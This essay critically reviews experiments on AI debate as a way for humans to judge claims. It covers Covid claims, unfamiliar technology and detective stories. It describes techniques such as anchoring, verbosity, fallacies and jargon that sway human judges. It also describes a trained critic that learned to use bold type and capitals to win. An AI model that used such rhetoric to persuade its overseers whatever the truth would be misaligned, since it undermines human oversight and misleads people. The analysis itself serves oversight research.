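*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about Covid-19. Many people have strong views on the subject, but scientific papers can settle particular questions about it. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The researchers screened claims against six criteria adapted from Irving and Askell's requirements for a good task, and kept 121. From a survey of 650 Americans, they chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

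Each judge first said whether a claim was true. In a debate, two copies of the language model GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, the judge questioned a single copy. The models could cite web pages, including pages of misinformation for the false side, but the judges saw only the models' arguments. The table shows how often judges were right before and after each debate or consultancy.

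| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The gains attributed to debate in the study's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are its advantage over consultancy. The advantage among sceptics could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2 in the main text, although a figure caption gives a much lower value).

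Debate did better than consultancy mainly because judges kept more of their right answers. Among mainstream judges, each method corrected slightly more than 40% of initially wrong answers. But these judges gave up 13% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 36% after consultancy. Across both groups, judges who started with the right answer and heard a consultant argue against it changed their minds about half the time.

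The judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy and only slightly worse than they did after debate.

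Part of debate's 10-point lead over consultancy may come from the design of the experiment. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. Practice and selection could both have raised the debate scores. They are less likely to explain why the 51 judges' answers improved between the start and end of a debate, though some judges might have corrected themselves on a second look without any debate.

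The judges' beliefs also had surprisingly little to do with their initial answers. Sceptics were right about 60% of the time before seeing any argument, and people with mainstream views about 64%. Believing that the virus was man-made, for example, gives a judge little reason to accept or reject another of the claims, that infected men produce more antibodies than women. Many of the debates therefore probably didn't challenge anything the judge cared about. The experiment shows that debate can help people who have strong views on a subject, but not that it can overcome those views.

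### Beliefs about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues connected the belief and the question more closely. Their participants first chose between a true and a false general statement about one of ten technologies. One pair was about whether anyone had developed aircraft that fly faster than sound. Participants then chose between two more specific statements. For supersonic aircraft, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, holding back an existing market. The other was that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up because the idea wasn't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed should find the second statement more plausible. The general and specific answers matched about two thirds of the time.

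Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The side defending the ban pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other side argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The judge knew less than the debaters and was told not to look anything up, but the experimenters didn't hide any text from the judge.

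In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who talked to a consultant. The rise with debate is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.028).

The final accuracy is less impressive than the rise. After debate, 53 of 92 people were right. If all 92 had guessed, the number right would be at least this far from half about 18% of the time. The result is also not clearly better than that for consultancy, after which 39 of 80 people were right (p is about 0.3). Debate's result therefore depends heavily on the group's low starting point. A group that happens to start at 41% will tend to move towards 50% if some of its members guess again.

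Two more groups help separate these explanations. They read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. The next table converts the percentages that Carro and colleagues report into numbers of people.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 66 | 80 | 21 | 7 |
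| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 53 | 57 | 18 | 14 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 | 18 |

In the first group, 23 people changed their answers. If those changes had nothing to do with the truth, the group would have gained about four right answers, because more people were wrong to begin with. It gained 15, so the low starting point explains perhaps a quarter of the improvement.

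Across the three debate groups, which had 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is probably a better estimate of debate's effect than the headline 16, and the final accuracy is clearly better than guessing. Debate's lead over consultancy is still uncertain (p is about 0.1), mostly because only 80 people took part in consultancy. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take nearly 400 people in each group. The two groups that improved least, consultancy and the people who later talked to models, also earned the least per hour, so differences in effort may have contributed.

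As in the Covid experiment, the methods differed most clearly in how often people who had been right changed to the wrong answer. After a debate, 16% of them did so, compared with 44% after consultancy, which uses a single adviser. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, though nobody seems to have planned the comparison in advance. Debate and consultancy corrected similar shares of the people who had been wrong, 35% and 41%.

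Debate also left many mistaken beliefs in place. Of the 45 people in the first group who began with the false general belief, 20% chose the right specific statement before the debate and 44% afterwards. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar subjects so that people's beliefs about them would be weak, and wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them. Beliefs that matter to someone's politics strongly affect how good an argument seems to them, so these beliefs are likely to be harder to correct.

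A fifth group of 89 people tested whether the effect of a debate carries over to a related question. After reading about American policy, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second, after it. This may well be a real benefit, but the plausible range for the second figure is 49% to 67%, so it could also be guessing. (The five groups add up to 493 people, slightly fewer than the 507 that the study gives as its total.)

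### Votes and discussions

To study voting, Carro and colleagues sorted existing participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. The majority vote in these groups was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

The weighted vote's 65.3% is the highest accuracy that people reached in the study, but neither it nor the majority vote's result shows that voting beats a single judge. The significance tests compare each group before and after the debate, and with 72 groups the final figures could be off by about 11 points either way. After the debate, the majority vote was right in 45 of the 72 groups (62.5%), close to the 63% expected from three judges who are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent errors. Giving confident people more weight raised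 the total by only two groups, to 47.

Judges' confidence was somewhat informative. Of the judges who were at least 85% sure after a debate, 75% were right, so they were overconfident but still more accurate than the judges as a whole. A developer could use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts need a second opinion.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people talked it over in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before talking and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Groups do much better on logic puzzles, where one member can prove the answer to the rest. Here nobody could look anything up, so a member who was right often had no way to show it.

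### Model judges with instructed beliefs

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to language models, with very uneven results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models could already answer the questions and began well above where people finished, so they had much less room to improve.

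Carro and colleagues created mistaken judges by telling models to hold the false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. They had instructed each model to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to revise its view if the debate gave good enough reasons. They acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model resolved the conflict between these instructions.

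In the Covid experiment, Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each human judge, giving it the person's age, politics, Covid beliefs and other details. The imitations were right in up to 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves, but they copied individual judges poorly. An imitation agreed with its human original in 66% of debates, and two unrelated judges with roughly those accuracies would agree in about 61% because both are usually right. A description of someone's beliefs therefore can't replace testing the person.

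Adding more models to a panel didn't reliably help either. Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement from using seven judges instead of three. Making three copies of one model reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Outvoted copies switched to the majority answer more often when they were right (26%) than when they were wrong (18%), so discussion tended to remove correct minority views.

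This pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these panels also had different invented personalities, so it's unclear which kind of variety helped.

### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

In both experiments, the opposing debaters were copies of one model with equivalent instructions, so neither side had a planned advantage in style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side such an advantage in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person earlier readers had suspected most. Each side described the scene, made its case and gave a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the evidence differently but were told not to invent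 any.

The researchers wrote a plain debate for each story and then rewrote one side's case and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

- Anchoring uses the early parts of an argument to fix a first impression that later evidence may not shift.
- Verbosity makes an argument longer.
- Fallacies include attacking a distorted version of the opponent's case and pretending that there are only two possibilities.
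- Jargon adds technical or legal language that makes an argument sound more expert.

Each technique had two versions for each side of each story, which, together with the four plain debates, made 68 debates. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without having read the story and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

On average, using a technique moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. This figure is half the difference between the share of people who chose a side when that side used the technique and the share who chose it when the opponent did. A side that would normally win 50% of verdicts would win about 59% if it used a technique and about 41% if its opponent did, a difference of about 17 points.

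The estimates for individual techniques were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The study therefore supports a claim about the four techniques together, but doesn't show which ones a developer should worry about most.

Three features of the design affect what the 8.6 points mean. First, Liu and colleagues tested every rewritten debate on six language models. They kept a rewrite only if at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated another. The result therefore reflects the effect of selected rewrites, which is probably larger than the effect of an average one. This kind of selection has some relevance to AI training, which also keeps whatever persuades the judge.

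Second, the opponent never answered the trick, because the researchers rewrote one side's turns and left the other side's as they were in the plain debate. An honest debater faced with a false choice between two suspects could have told the judge there was a third, but the debater here was still replying to the original argument, which the judge hadn't seen. Debate is supposed to protect judges through rebuttal, and the experiment largely removed that protection.

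Third, the verbosity technique changed more than style, because it gave the verbose side an additional reason for its accusation. Giving that reason some weight isn't necessarily a mistake, so verbosity's 11.1 points may partly reflect reasonable judgment.

Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, which seems larger than the effect of any of the techniques. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, and the first two may just have been easier. The main result is less vulnerable to this problem because every technique appeared on both sides of every story, although four stories are still a small sample of possible disputes.

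After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias, and only 88 correctly said which side had used a technique. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Recognising the technique may have helped them resist it, but people who had already decided against a side may also have been more willing to call it biased.

Judges who explained their verdicts by pointing to physical evidence, rather than a suspect's motive or opportunity, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This too is only a correlation, and physical evidence may have been more helpful in some stories than in others. To test whether focusing on physical evidence improves accuracy, an experimenter could tell half the judges to list that evidence before deciding.

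### How debate can help and still reward style

Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared two versions of a debate. Liu's team didn't ask for a verdict beforehand or include people who saw no debate, so their experiment can't show whether debate helped or harmed anyone overall.

A rough example combines the two results. Suppose people are right 50% of the time without help and 60% after a debate in a plain style. If only the dishonest side uses a trick worth 8.6 points, accuracy falls to about 51%, which erases almost all the benefit of debate. If only the honest side uses it, accuracy rises to about 69%. If both do, the effects may cancel out, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this. The numbers come from different tasks, so the example only illustrates how an effect of this size could matter.

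There is a little evidence that rhetoric on both sides cancels out. In one version of the Covid experiment with model judges, the debaters knew the judge's politics and beliefs and were encouraged to use them. The judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 77.3% when the debaters knew nothing about them. But these judges were models with assigned personalities, and people might respond differently to arguments tailored to them.

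In training, a debater in the rough example would win 60% of debates when defending the truth and 40% when defending a falsehood. Being right therefore adds 20 percentage points to the win rate, while a trick adds 8.6 points whichever answer it supports, so training would encourage debaters both to find the truth and to use tricks. Something similar happened in Google DeepMind's training experiment, where the critic learned to use bold type and capital letters while the solutions stayed accurate. The danger is greater if some tricks work better for liars, or if training finds tricks that raise the win rate more than being right does. Liu and colleagues estimated a single effect for both sides, and none of these experiments trained debaters against people.

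Some protections against rhetoric may be simple, such as giving both sides the same word limit. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, limiting the length of an AI's messages removed its persuasive lead over expert humans. Fallacies and jargon are harder to ban, so judges would depend on an opponent to point them out, or on a checklist like the ones Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing from the courts.

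One experiment could measure both how much debate helps and how sensitive it is to tricks. People would answer a question, read a debate, and then answer again. There would be four kinds of debate: neither side uses a technique, both sides use it, only the honest side uses it, or only the dishonest side uses it. The opponent could reply to what was actually said. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from 51% would take about 520 people for each kind, or roughly 2,100 in all. At the $4.50 that Liu and colleagues paid for 15 minutes, that would cost about $9,400 before recruitment fees and bonuses.
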